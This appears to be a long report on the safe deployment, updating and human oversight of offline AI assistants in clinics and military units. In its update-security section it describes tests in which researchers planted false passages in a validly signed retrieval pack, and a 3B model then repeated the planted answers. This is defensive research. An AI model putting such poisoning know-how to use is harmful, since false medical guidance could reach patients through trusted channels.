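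When a user overrides the assistant by rejecting or ignoring its advice, that comes closer to a judgement of whether the advice was right, though the user may be wrong. Noori and colleagues also studied a system in Vietnam that warned of worsening tetanus. For one patient, a clinician dismissed or doubted five alerts that came within six hours of the disease reaching its most severe grade. Clinicians also ignored more alerts about the sickest patients, perhaps because they already knew those patients were in danger. A user who accepts every answer produces no overrides, and a phone has no record of what a nurse did after reading an answer unless she enters it.

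The model's own confidence may not help identify wrong answers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the 3B model that Apple makes available to app developers. Its average stated confidence was about 99 percent, and this confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). A classifier using 15 visible features, including length and cautious wording, reached only 0.55.

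Asking the model the same question five times and comparing the answers worked better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics. On Ren's tablet, five answers would take more than three and a half minutes, which is too long during a delivery. But the device could repeat the day's 20 questions overnight while charging, which would take about 72 minutes, and first upload those with inconsistent answers. Comparing answers would miss errors the model makes every time, such as the stable, dangerous ones in the radiology study by Wind and colleagues.

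### How long a fault can stay hidden

Suppose 200 devices each answer 20 questions a day, and one answer in 2,000 has a serious fault. Users then receive two faulty answers a day. If they report 5 percent of these, the first report comes after about 10 days on average.

If each device connects every 14 days, the report takes about 7 more days to reach the developer. Even if the developer fixes the fault at once, the fix takes about another 7 days to reach each device. The fault therefore lasts roughly 24 days, and users receive 48 faulty answers. There is about a 5 percent chance that nobody reports the fault in the first 30 days, in which case it lasts much longer.

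A reporting rate of 5 percent may be too optimistic. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a connected clinical assistant whose users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6 percent. If users reported faults at that rate, the first report would take about 31 days and the total would rise to about 90 faulty answers. A serious fault might prompt more reports than an ordinary answer, but only if users notice it. Resident doctors used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it much more often, so a fault that mainly affected residents could stay hidden longer.

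A connected provider can use software to screen every answer instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose the screening catches half of the faulty answers, staff check its warnings the same day, and the offline devices connect on different days.

| System | First warning reaches the developer | Fix reaches users | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, all answers screened | After about 1 day | The same day | About 2 |
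| Connected, user reports only | After about 10 days | The same day | About 20 |
| Offline, full logs uploaded and screened | After about 5 days | About 7 days later | About 24 |
| Offline, user reports only | After about 17 days | About 7 days later | About 48 |

Uploading full logs halves the number of faulty answers without any extra connections. About 14 of the 200 devices connect each day, and any of them may upload evidence of the fault. If a whole military unit returns to base on the same day, the number of faulty answers depends largely on whether the developer can finish the fix before the unit leaves.

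Screening also creates work. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers, staff must check about 40 answers a day to find one real fault, which takes two hours at three minutes each. Ren's judge wrongly failed 16 percent of the criteria that physicians considered met. If it flagged good answers at the same rate, checking the 640 flagged answers a day would take 32 hours.

User reports are valuable even when software screens every answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models resolved 9 to 32 percent more problems when they had users' feedback, but LLM judges often preferred the versions written without it. A provider that relied on these judges could dismiss useful complaints.

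### Aletheia, which sends no reports

*Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, July 2026) describes an assistant of the same name for district hospitals and health centres in sub-Saharan Africa. The assistant runs a 3B model on an ordinary laptop and suggests diagnoses and tests. After installation, it never opens a network connection or sends usage reports, and it has no update or rollback functions by design.

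Walusimbi and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a clinic without a reliable connection can't depend on a mechanism that needs one. The second is that reports from a clinical tool raise governance questions, and they think a research prototype is the wrong place to settle those in advance.

The first reason is a good argument against live monitoring, but a log can be uploaded later, when there is a connection, or carried out on a memory stick. The second is stronger, since patients and hospitals should have a say in what leaves the building. But Aletheia's saved cases contain symptoms, an age range and sex but no names, and software checks any free text for identifying details. A lost laptop, or a report containing the same information, would disclose little.

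Because the developers receive no reports, they can't learn from the mistakes clinicians find. Clinicians can correct an answer and save it, and the laptop will offer the corrected version in matching cases. But the correction stays on that laptop, so ten hospitals could correct the same mistake and it could still occur at an eleventh. If a clinician saves a bad correction, nobody outside the hospital will see it.

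Field reports would be especially useful because Aletheia has had so little testing. It put the right diagnosis first in 8 of 10 test cases but scored only 20 percent on recommending medical tests. Code outside the model refuses requests for drug doses, which reduces one serious risk but doesn't catch a missed diagnosis.

If the 200 devices in the example ran Aletheia, the two faulty answers a day, or about 730 a year, would continue until somebody contacted the developers and new software was installed by hand on each laptop. The team plans an independent study of at least 500 patient cases, but with one answer per case, 500 cases would have only a 22 percent chance of including a fault that affects one answer in 2,000.

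Two of the researchers run the company that intends to sell Aletheia, and selling it may create a legal duty to monitor it. An export button could help without adding a network connection. Clinicians would review their saved corrections, copy the ones they are willing to share to a memory stick, and give it to the next person travelling to town.

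## Updating, recalling and protecting an offline assistant

Finding a fault protects people only once the correction reaches the devices. How quickly and safely this can happen depends partly on which part of the assistant has to change.

### Four kinds of update

The table adapts a comparison by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, who based it on their own judgement rather than measurements. The two exact sizes are MAM-AI's.

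| What changes | Size | Can a person review it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Kilobytes | Yes | Restore the old text |
| Documents and search index | 275 MB | The documents, but not the index | Withdraw the pack |
| Adapter | Megabytes | No | Remove the adapter |
| Whole model | 3.66 GB | No | Reinstall the previous version |

At 1 megabit per second, MAM-AI's model would take about eight hours to download, its documents 37 minutes, and new instructions less than a second. Ren therefore also lets users install everything over a USB cable or from a memory card.

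Fine-tuning Aletheia, the Ugandan laptop assistant with no update function, produced about 60 million new numbers, which would fit in a 120 MB adapter. Walusimbi and colleagues merged them into the model instead, so correcting the fine-tuning would mean copying the whole 1.93 GB file to each laptop again.

A small update can still have a large effect. In Ren's tests, new instructions alone made MAM-AI's model much more helpful and Gemma 3n more dangerous. Anyone can read the instructions, but reading them would not have revealed these effects. Adding a document has more predictable effects because it mainly changes answers to questions for which the search finds that document. It can supply a new dose, but it can't make the model better at using the documents it is given.

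### From guideline to signed pack

When a guideline changes, a publisher has to prepare a new knowledge pack, a signed bundle containing documents and their search index, to update the offline assistant. The publisher could be the app's developer, a health ministry or a military medical command. Its experts choose and review the documents, and its software indexes them.

The publisher should compute the embeddings once, on a larger computer. On the Raspberry Pi that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used, embedding 950 passages took 29 minutes, while checking a finished pack took about 4 milliseconds and loading it took under 3 seconds. At that embedding rate, MAM-AI's 63,650 passages would take about 32 hours, though a phone with a different embedding model might be faster.

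The publisher's software then writes a manifest, a list of each file's hash. The manifest also gives the pack's name, its expiry date, the embedding model it needs, the key used to sign it, and a sequence number that goes up with each release. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend adding the documents' origins and the questions used to set any retrieval threshold. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and each device checks the signature with the matching public key.

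The signed pack can then travel by any route, including on a hand-carried memory stick, because the device will reject it if anyone has altered it. The stick could still carry malicious software, so an isolated hospital should scan it on a separate computer first.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the private key approved exactly these files. The pack may still be out of date, an unauthorised person may have the key, the index may not suit the device, or the doses may be wrong.

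Some assistants have weaker checks. MAM-AI's bundle includes a hash for every document, which reveals an altered file only if the attacker couldn't also replace the hash. Aletheia's installer checks the model file's length and opening bytes, which catches an incomplete download but not a change that leaves the length and those bytes the same.

### Nine update attacks on a Raspberry Pi

In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis reported testing their Raspberry Pi with nine packs that it should have rejected. They compared a basic check of the signature and hashes with a layered check that also covered version, expiry, revoked keys and compatibility. A revoked key is one the publisher no longer trusts, for example because someone has stolen it.

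| Pack offered to the device | Signature and hashes alone | What made the layered check reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Sequence number |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Sequence number |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Expiry date |
| Index for a different embedding model | Accepted | Compatibility |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | List of revoked keys |
| Signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Signature did not match the named key |
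| Unknown signer | Rejected | List of trusted keys |
| Altered passage | Rejected | Hash |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Hash |

The basic check accepted six of the nine cases, and the layered check rejected all nine. The extra checks added only about 0.02 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave them out. Some of these cases could also happen without an attacker, for example if a nurse accidentally reinstalled a withdrawn dose from last year's memory stick.

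The researchers chose the attacks and wrote checks to stop them, so a perfect score shows only that the checks work as designed. The first version of the checks accepted the pack that was signed with a revoked key but named the current one, and the researchers noticed the flaw only during a review. A small app developer could easily make a similar mistake and would do better to build on an established system such as The Update Framework, which divides signing among several keys with different roles. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no such standard tailored to RAG.

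They also left several assumptions untested. For example, the layered check works only if an attacker can't reset the sequence number stored on the device and a power cut during activation can't leave the pack half installed. Power cuts are common in many rural clinics, so a developer should test that case by switching the device off partway through an update.

### A valid signature on false information

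The researchers then added 150 false passages to the 950 real ones and signed the new pack with the proper key. Both checks accepted it, as expected. The researchers asked the 3B model 30 questions it had answered correctly before the update. This time it answered none correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, gave a different wrong answer to one, and abstained on 15.

The retrieval threshold blocked none of the 14 planted answers, and the later checks on whether the passages supported the answers caught only one. This makes sense, because the false passages did support the false answers.

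The test favoured the attacker in one way, because about one passage in seven was false and all the false passages targeted the 30 questions. It doesn't show how few false passages an attack would need. However, the false passages followed a template, so a person reviewing the pack might have spotted them.

An honest mistake would pass the same checks. If an editor types 50 mg instead of 5 mg and the publisher signs the pack, every device will accept the wrong dose. The publisher therefore has to catch false information before signing. Ideally, a second person reviews changes, and the signing software requires that person's approval.

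That reviewer can read only the passages that changed. MAM-AI gives each passage an identifier computed from its text, so comparing the identifiers in two packs would reveal every new or edited passage. At one minute each, 150 changed passages would take two and a half hours to read, compared with more than 1,000 hours for all 63,650.

The publisher can also rerun old test questions. That would have exposed the poisoned pack immediately, but only because the questions covered the targeted facts. If a pack contains 2,000 doses and the test covers 300 of them, the test has an 85 percent chance of missing a single altered dose.

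### Activation and rollback

Replacing files while the assistant is using them could leave it with new documents and an old index. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a connected assistant, used by scientists who submit protein structures, that avoids this problem. When any document changes, it builds a complete new index beside the old one, then switches over without interrupting the service. A phone could do the same with a finished pack, and a power cut before the switch would leave the old pack working. With packs the size of MAM-AI's, the phone would need another 275 MB of storage.

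A more cautious publisher could introduce an update in stages. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) applies this approach to a robot arm. The new version first runs in "shadow" mode, where its output has no effect, and then enters limited use. If it fails there, the software restores the previous version and logs the reason.

A shadow test on a phone would require answering each question twice, so the phone would have to generate the second set of answers overnight while charging. The publisher could also send the pack to ten of 200 phones first. If those phones connect every 14 days, the last of them may take two weeks to receive the pack and another two to report a problem. A delay of up to four weeks is acceptable for adding a chapter on breastfeeding but far too slow for withdrawing a dose.

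Rollback also conflicts with the sequence check, which blocks older packs. If version 8 is faulty, devices will reject version 7, but the publisher can re-release the contents of version 7 as version 9. At clinics the publisher can't reach, the device could keep version 7 and let an authorised person switch back to it, but it must not offer versions that the publisher has recalled for safety reasons.

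### Hospital pumps that kept old dose limits

Smart infusion pumps give some idea of how slowly updates spread. These pumps deliver drugs into a vein and warn the nurse if the programmed dose is outside the limits in a stored drug library. Hospitals send new libraries over Wi-Fi, but someone has to restart each pump and press a series of keys to finish the installation.

Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues (2019), in *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*, studied three hospitals over two years. After each library release, half the pumps took at least 6 days to update, and 80 percent took at least 15 days. In each hospital, staff programmed at least 16 percent of infusions with an outdated library. Two infusions of high-risk drugs, propofol and potassium chloride, should have triggered an alert but didn't. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended patient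 safety risks due wireless smart infusion pump library update delays*, neither patient was harmed.

The last few pumps can take much longer. DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan (2018), in *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays*, found delays in 11 of 12 American health systems, with medians from 22 to 192 days and a maximum of 661. They measured each delay up to the last alert from a pump still using the old library, so these figures describe the slowest pumps rather than typical ones. All the pumps were one brand.

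Better management helps but doesn't remove the delay. At Parkview Health, 75 percent of pumps typically have the new library within 72 hours, according to *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*. Staff then have to find the rest in storage rooms, in ambulances and at other sites. Olson and Bouchard (2024) report in *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process* that their Wisconsin hospital raised its update rate but still struggled to reach every pump promptly.

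These pumps were networked, and the delay came largely from the step that needed a person. An offline assistant may have that delay as well as the wait for a connection, so its developer should let a checked pack install automatically the next time the device is idle and charging.

### A dose withdrawn during a month offline

Suppose a clinic receives its latest pack and loses its connection the same day. That evening, the health ministry withdraws a drug dose from its guidelines. The connection returns 30 days later. Staff ask the assistant 100 questions a day, of which ten are about doses and one is about the withdrawn dose.

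| Policy | Answers with the old dose | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry date | 30 | 0 |
| Assistant stops working after 14 days | 14 | 1,600 |
| Warning of age after 14 days | 30, including 16 with a warning | 0 |
| Only doses withheld after 14 days | 14 | 160 |

Without an expiry date, the nurses get the old dose for the whole month and have no reason to doubt it. If the assistant stops answering after 14 days, it avoids 16 answers with the old dose but withholds 1,584 others. Ignoring other errors, stopping is worthwhile only if an answer with the old dose does more than 99 times as much harm as a missing answer.

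In practice the trade-off is worse, because the assistant can't know whether anyone has withdrawn a dose. If that happens in one outage out of ten, stopping the assistant prevents an average of one bad answer for every 1,000 withheld. To justify stopping it, an old dose would have to be 999 times as harmful as a missing answer. Some overdoses may be that harmful, but a patient could also die if a midwife loses all help during an emergency. Withholding only doses brings the ratio back to 99.

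*MedBeads* (2026), a design for patient records, leaves a similar choice to each hospital. While a revised guideline is rolling out, a hospital could allow the previous signed version for a limited time, force the update when someone opens a record, or block high-risk uses until the update arrives. A phone without a connection can't force an update, so only the first and third options remain.

A warning keeps all the answers available, but nurses have to notice it. *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates*, a survey of five health systems in Indianapolis, found that only 18 percent of respondents knew that a running pump might not have the latest library. It attributed this partly to the version being hard to find on the pump. An assistant should therefore put the date next to the dose, not on a settings page. Nurses would probably stop reading a warning that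 appeared on all 1,600 answers. Showing it only on doses would reduce the number of answers with warnings to 160.

For a midwife with no one to ask, it is probably best for the assistant to show a warning on ordinary doses after two weeks and block a short list of the most dangerous ones. Choosing that list would need clinical judgement, because blocking the dose of a drug for heavy bleeding could be worse than showing an outdated one.

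A military unit may need some information to expire much sooner. An evacuation route can become dangerous within hours, so it makes sense to hide an expired one, while guidance on treating burns can stay available for months. Each document should therefore have its own expiry date. If the whole assistant stopped when its pack expired, an opponent could disable it by jamming the unit's connection until then.

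### Clocks and recall notices

An expiry date works only if the device has the correct date. A phone's clock may be wrong after its battery has been flat for a while, and users can change it. The phone will keep using an expired pack if its clock is behind, and will treat a valid pack as expired if its clock is ahead. A nurse might also set the clock back to get a dose recommendation that the expiry had blocked.

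The assistant can catch some of these errors by storing the latest date recorded so far and treating any earlier one as unreliable. The signing date on a new pack gives another reliable lower limit for the current date. These precautions don't help with a clock that is fast or has stopped. Satellite navigation signals carry the time and need no internet connection, but an opponent can jam or fake them. If the date seems unreliable, the assistant should tell the user.

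To revoke a pack or key, the publisher announces that it is no longer valid, and the announcement has to reach the device. A sequence number stops the device from going back to an older pack, but as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out, the device can't use it to detect that somebody is withholding a newer one. A device that never connects, like a laptop running Aletheia, will receive a revocation notice only if a person delivers it.

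However, a recall notice can be much smaller than an update. One text message carries 140 bytes. A signature of the type used on the Raspberry Pi takes 64 bytes, which leaves 76 for the pack's number and the passage to block. A clinic without mobile data may still receive text messages, and a military unit under radio silence could receive the notice by broadcast without transmitting. If neither works, somebody can phone or visit the clinic, and the staff can put a note on the wall.

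Blocking the passage may not stop MAM-AI from giving the old dose, because its model always tries to answer and could repeat a dose it learned in training. The new pack should state that the dose is no longer valid and give the replacement. The same dose may also appear in several guidelines, so the publisher has to search the whole collection. Saved answers can cause the same problem, since Aletheia can show clinicians a stored assessment months later. It displays the age of old assessments, but an update should also flag those that rely on withdrawn advice.

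### How much to retest

Every update creates a configuration that nobody has tested. The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. Repeating every test would be safest, but if that takes three weeks, an update that changes a recommended dose will reach users three weeks late.

New weights or a new adapter can affect any answer, so they need the full set of tests on the actual device. New instructions need nearly as much testing, given how they affected MAM-AI and Gemma 3n. A change to the search needs testing with real users' questions. Ren's rerankers, for example, helped on a benchmark but not on the Kenyan cases.

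When an update changes only documents, the publisher can run all the test questions through the old search and the new one, then generate new answers only for the questions that bring up different passages. If a question brings up exactly the same passages and nothing else has changed, the model receives the same prompt. It will then give the same answer, provided that it always picks the most likely token and runs on the same chip and software. If 64 of MAM-AI's 3,185 search questions bring up different passages, one tablet taking 43 seconds per answer can generate the new answers in about 46 minutes.

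Someone still has to judge those answers, even if every new passage is correct. Okenla and colleagues found that a correct passage can make an answer worse if it doesn't fit the question. New documents also change the similarity scores, so a developer who uses a retrieval threshold should recalibrate it.

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), on updates to personal AI agents, describes a useful way to test repairs. The developer replays the known failures, and the repaired version passes only if it repeats none of them and scores at least as high for usefulness as the earlier version. It then takes a separate admission test. For a clinical assistant, the developer would keep every question that has produced a dangerous answer and replay it before each release. The admission test should use questions that played no part in the repair.

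The usefulness rule is too strict when the score is noisy. If two versions are equally good, the new one will score lower about half the time by chance. Allowing the score to drop by a small margin, fixed in advance as in a non-inferiority test, would avoid rejecting many good updates. An assistant that counts as a medical device may also need the regulator to approve a plan for such changes in advance.

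For an urgent recall, the publisher can run a short test to check that blocking the old dose works and that related questions still get safe answers, then apply the block. The full replacement can follow after proper testing.

Devices that miss updates can also end up with a mix of old and new components. If the model, embedding model, instructions and documents each exist in two versions, there are 16 possible combinations. The developer should test a few complete sets and have the device reject any other combination. A phone that has missed three releases should be able to update directly to the latest set.

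### Lost and captured devices

A lost phone or captured laptop may contain the model, the documents, the users' questions and keys. MAM-AI's model and guidelines are public, so losing them would reveal very little. A military model may have been trained on sensitive documents, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that attackers can sometimes extract training text from a model's weights. A unit should therefore protect the model as carefully as those documents.

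Encrypting the whole device protects it best when it is switched off. While the assistant is running, the key is usually in memory, so the device should lock itself after a short idle period. A medic wearing gloves can't keep typing a long password, so a physical token or a short code that works only on that device is more practical.

Owners of connected phones can often erase them remotely, but the command won't reach an offline device. The device could erase itself after too many wrong codes or after a set time without an authorised user, but either safeguard could destroy a medic's only reference during a long operation. Storing less, as Aletheia does, avoids that risk. For example, a military unit could load only the documents it needs for one mission.

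The key that signs updates should never be on a device in the field, because a thief who obtained it could sign false packs for every other device. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis generated theirs on the Raspberry Pi for convenience, but they say that a real publisher should keep it elsewhere. The public key doesn't need to be secret, because it can only check signatures. If the devices need any secret keys, each device should have different ones, so that losing one device doesn't expose the rest.

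When a device disappears, the clinic or base should report it at once and block its access to the server, so that it can't download new documents or upload false logs. If the device turns up again, someone may have changed the software that checks the signatures. The safest course is to copy any records that investigators need, erase the device and reinstall everything from a trusted source before using it again.

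## Human oversight by users, commanders and developers

If an offline assistant gives a wrong answer while a patient is waiting, usually only the person holding the device can keep it from affecting the patient's care. A supervisor may find out days later, and the developer may never find out.

### What it takes to check an answer

To check an answer, a user needs enough knowledge to notice something odd, time to look into it, a source other than the model, and ideally somebody to ask. A nurse-midwife alone on a night shift in Zanzibar may have only the source. Without full midwifery training, she may not notice a wrong dose. MAM-AI lets her open the guideline page behind an answer, but she can't stop to read it while a woman is bleeding. A combat medic probably knows the common injuries well, but may know much less about keeping a casualty alive on the third day without evacuation. Jamming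 can also prevent a call to a surgeon.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that a language model's diagnosis is harder to check than a spot that software marks on a scan. The doctor can look at the spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one alone. This hypothesis fits a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access may not have been able to tell when to believe the model.

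A dose is easier to check, because the user can compare one number with one line in a protocol.

### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested for this bias in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians.

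Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for their reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some of that gap may not be automation bias, because the control group had correct advice on those cases and nobody worked without AI. Even a physician who ignored a planted error would have lacked the help that the control group received. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced automation bias.

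Experience gives users some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. No patient depended on the result, and real products make far fewer mistakes than the simulated one.

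A missing suggestion can mislead people too. In another study in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71 percent alone but only 39 percent with the AI. The study was small, but its result is worrying for users of a small language model. MAM-AI's model covered less than a third of the key facts in the Kenyan cases, and a nurse who reads a list of sensible steps on the screen may not think of one that is missing.

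Other experiments found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice, while in 29 they corrected a mistake of their own. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI suggestion to harmful effect in 12 of 5,264 assessments, or 0.2 percent.

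The results are easier to compare after separating the assistant's errors from the users' response to them:

harm rate = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users act on.

The lung model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assessments, so about one wrong suggestion in ten did harm. The overall rate of harm was low mainly because the model was so accurate. MAM-AI lacks this advantage, since the LLM judge rated about 16 percent of its answers as potentially harmful. If nurses acted on one in ten of those answers, 1.6 percent of all questions would lead to a potentially harmful action. If they acted on half, 8 percent would.

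### Military users

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey combined studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review found that people are especially likely to skip an independent check when they are under a heavy mental load.

The Brazilian image analysts who took the test on their air force's manual also wrote a target report without AI. Dantas and colleagues then had them rate the work, and they gave it an average of 6 out of 7 for mental demand and 5 for effort. Users would most welcome an assistant for work like this, but would also be most tempted to accept a plausible answer. The analysts have not yet used the assistant, so it is unknown how often they would accept a wrong radar identification. The team plans to compare manual and assisted work.

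Until then, the medical trials are the best guide to how a medic might respond to a language model's mistakes, but they leave out some features of military life. A medic may trust a tool more because the command issued it, or hesitate to overrule it when a superior will read the log.

### When the assistant stops working

An offline assistant keeps working when the network fails, but its device can break, overheat or run out of power. The user then has to work without it, possibly after months of relying on its help.

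The evidence on skill loss in doctors comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the video. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before they got the AI, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study covered 1,443 procedures but had no control group, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some or all of the drop.

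*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports a more reassuring result from one Japanese centre, based on 4,712 patients over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and the endoscopists who had been better at the start improved. Only half of the centre's endoscopy units had the AI, so doctors still regularly worked without it. This may have preserved their skills, though the study did not test this.

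*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments, but with lay people and school-level tasks. In the first, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent in the control group, and skipped nearly twice as many.

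That comparison favoured the control group because the researchers excluded participants who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying from the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI became available. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent but remained statistically significant.

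In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may be due more to the people than to the hints. All of these tests took place within minutes of the help ending, so they can't show what happens to a medic's skills over a six-month deployment.

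*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill, from never-skilling, in which a person never learns a skill because the AI does the work that would have taught it. Never-skilling is probably the greater risk for a nurse who has an AI assistant on her phone when she starts delivering babies. But without it she may have no guideline at all, and an assistant that explains its advice could also teach her.

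The same article describes mis-skilling, or learning something wrong from the AI. Mis-skilling makes a recall less effective than it looks. If the assistant has given a nurse the same wrong dose ten times, she may have memorised it and stopped asking. She could then keep using that dose even after a new knowledge pack corrects it on the phone, so the phone should also notify her that the dose has changed.

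A clinic or unit could limit all of these problems by practising without the device. A supervisor could switch it off halfway through a simulated emergency and see how the staff manage.

### Remedies for the lone user

Many designers try to prevent automation bias by showing users the source of an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answers with citations, judged whether the citations supported them, and could change their own. The assistant used an open-weight model, so a hospital with a suitable server could run something similar offline.

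Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The citations had opposite effects depending on whether the assistant was right.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the assistant | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
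| Physician right, assistant wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign citations at random, so wrong answers with a convincing source may have come from harder questions. The result is still a serious warning for offline assistants, because their unsupported answers can share words with a retrieved passage, as they did on the Raspberry Pi. Sources are worth showing because they helped far more often than they hurt, but users still need to check answers that cite them.

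The app could also ask for the user's own judgement before showing its answer. Chanda's physicians all committed to an answer first, yet they still gave up 15 of those 23 correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so a designer need not insist on one order. Asking first also gives the user practice and leaves a record from which a reviewer can count how often users abandoned a correct answer after seeing the assistant's. The app should skip this step during an emergency.

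The evidence for warnings is stronger. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians and six written cases, again with planted errors in three. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two warnings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

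The rating and colour came from three other language models. A hospital server could run all of them, but a phone that can barely run one model can't. Three models can also give the same wrong answer, as in the radiology study by Wind and colleagues. Given how convincing citations affected the physicians in Chanda's study, showing green for a wrong dose could be worse than showing no colour. A phone could at least display the assistant's test score, which takes no computing power.

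A developer can also reduce the number of answers that need checking by limiting what the assistant covers. EaseHealth leaves out doses and Aletheia refuses to give them. The user then has to get the dose somewhere else, and a printed protocol is a good candidate because it needs no battery and a pharmacist can approve every word. It can be out of date, however, and long manuals are slow to use. The Brazilian analysts did very well with theirs but needed nearly three minutes per question. A card with the dozen most dangerous doses would be much faster, and the assistant could handle the many questions that no card covers.

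None of the experiments above tested a limited scope or a paper card. A hospital could compare them in simulated emergencies at little cost.

### Supervisors and commanders

A supervisor who wasn't there can read the log afterwards, but it shows what the user did next only if somebody entered it. Sánchez cites the ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that clinicians should be able to justify following or rejecting an AI recommendation with reasons beyond the fact that the system made it, and should record those reasons. A midwife could do this after the birth in a few words, such as "matches the ward protocol".

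Reviewers should read the exchange before they learn how the patient fared, because a reasonable decision can look careless to someone who knows the patient died. They should also look for good advice that users ignored. The physicians with GPT-4 may have lost much of its benefit that way. If reviewers punished users only for trusting bad advice, users would learn to stop using the assistant.

The review comes too late for the first patient, so a supervisor can do more by deciding beforehand what a lone user may do without asking. US policy on autonomous weapons takes a similar approach. CSIS notes that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, not continuous oversight. The orders for an assistant in a clinic or an aid post might look like this invented example.

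| Situation | Standing order |
|---|---|
| Routine question, such as how to store a vaccine | Act on the answer |
| Dose that is on the printed card | Use the card |
| Dose that isn't on the card | Open the cited page before giving the drug |
| The answer contradicts the user's training | Call for help; if nobody is in reach, follow the training and record why |
| The plan would use up the last blood or delay evacuation | The senior person present decides |

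The fourth order is debatable because it suits an experienced medic better than a nurse with little training, who may be wrong more often than the assistant. A manager could write different orders for the two, based on how each performs in tests with and without the device.

### Responsibility when nobody saw the exchange

Suppose a medic asks the assistant for the dose of a painkiller, gives the casualty ten times too much, and loses the laptop on the way out. Several failures could have caused the overdose.

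| Possible cause | Record that would show it | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The medic entered the wrong drug strength | The question | The medic, or the designer of the input form |
| The stored manual contained a wrong dose | The document version | The publisher of the knowledge pack |
| The model misread a correct passage | The passage and the answer | The developer |
| The laptop had missed a recall | The date of the last update | Whoever manages the updates |
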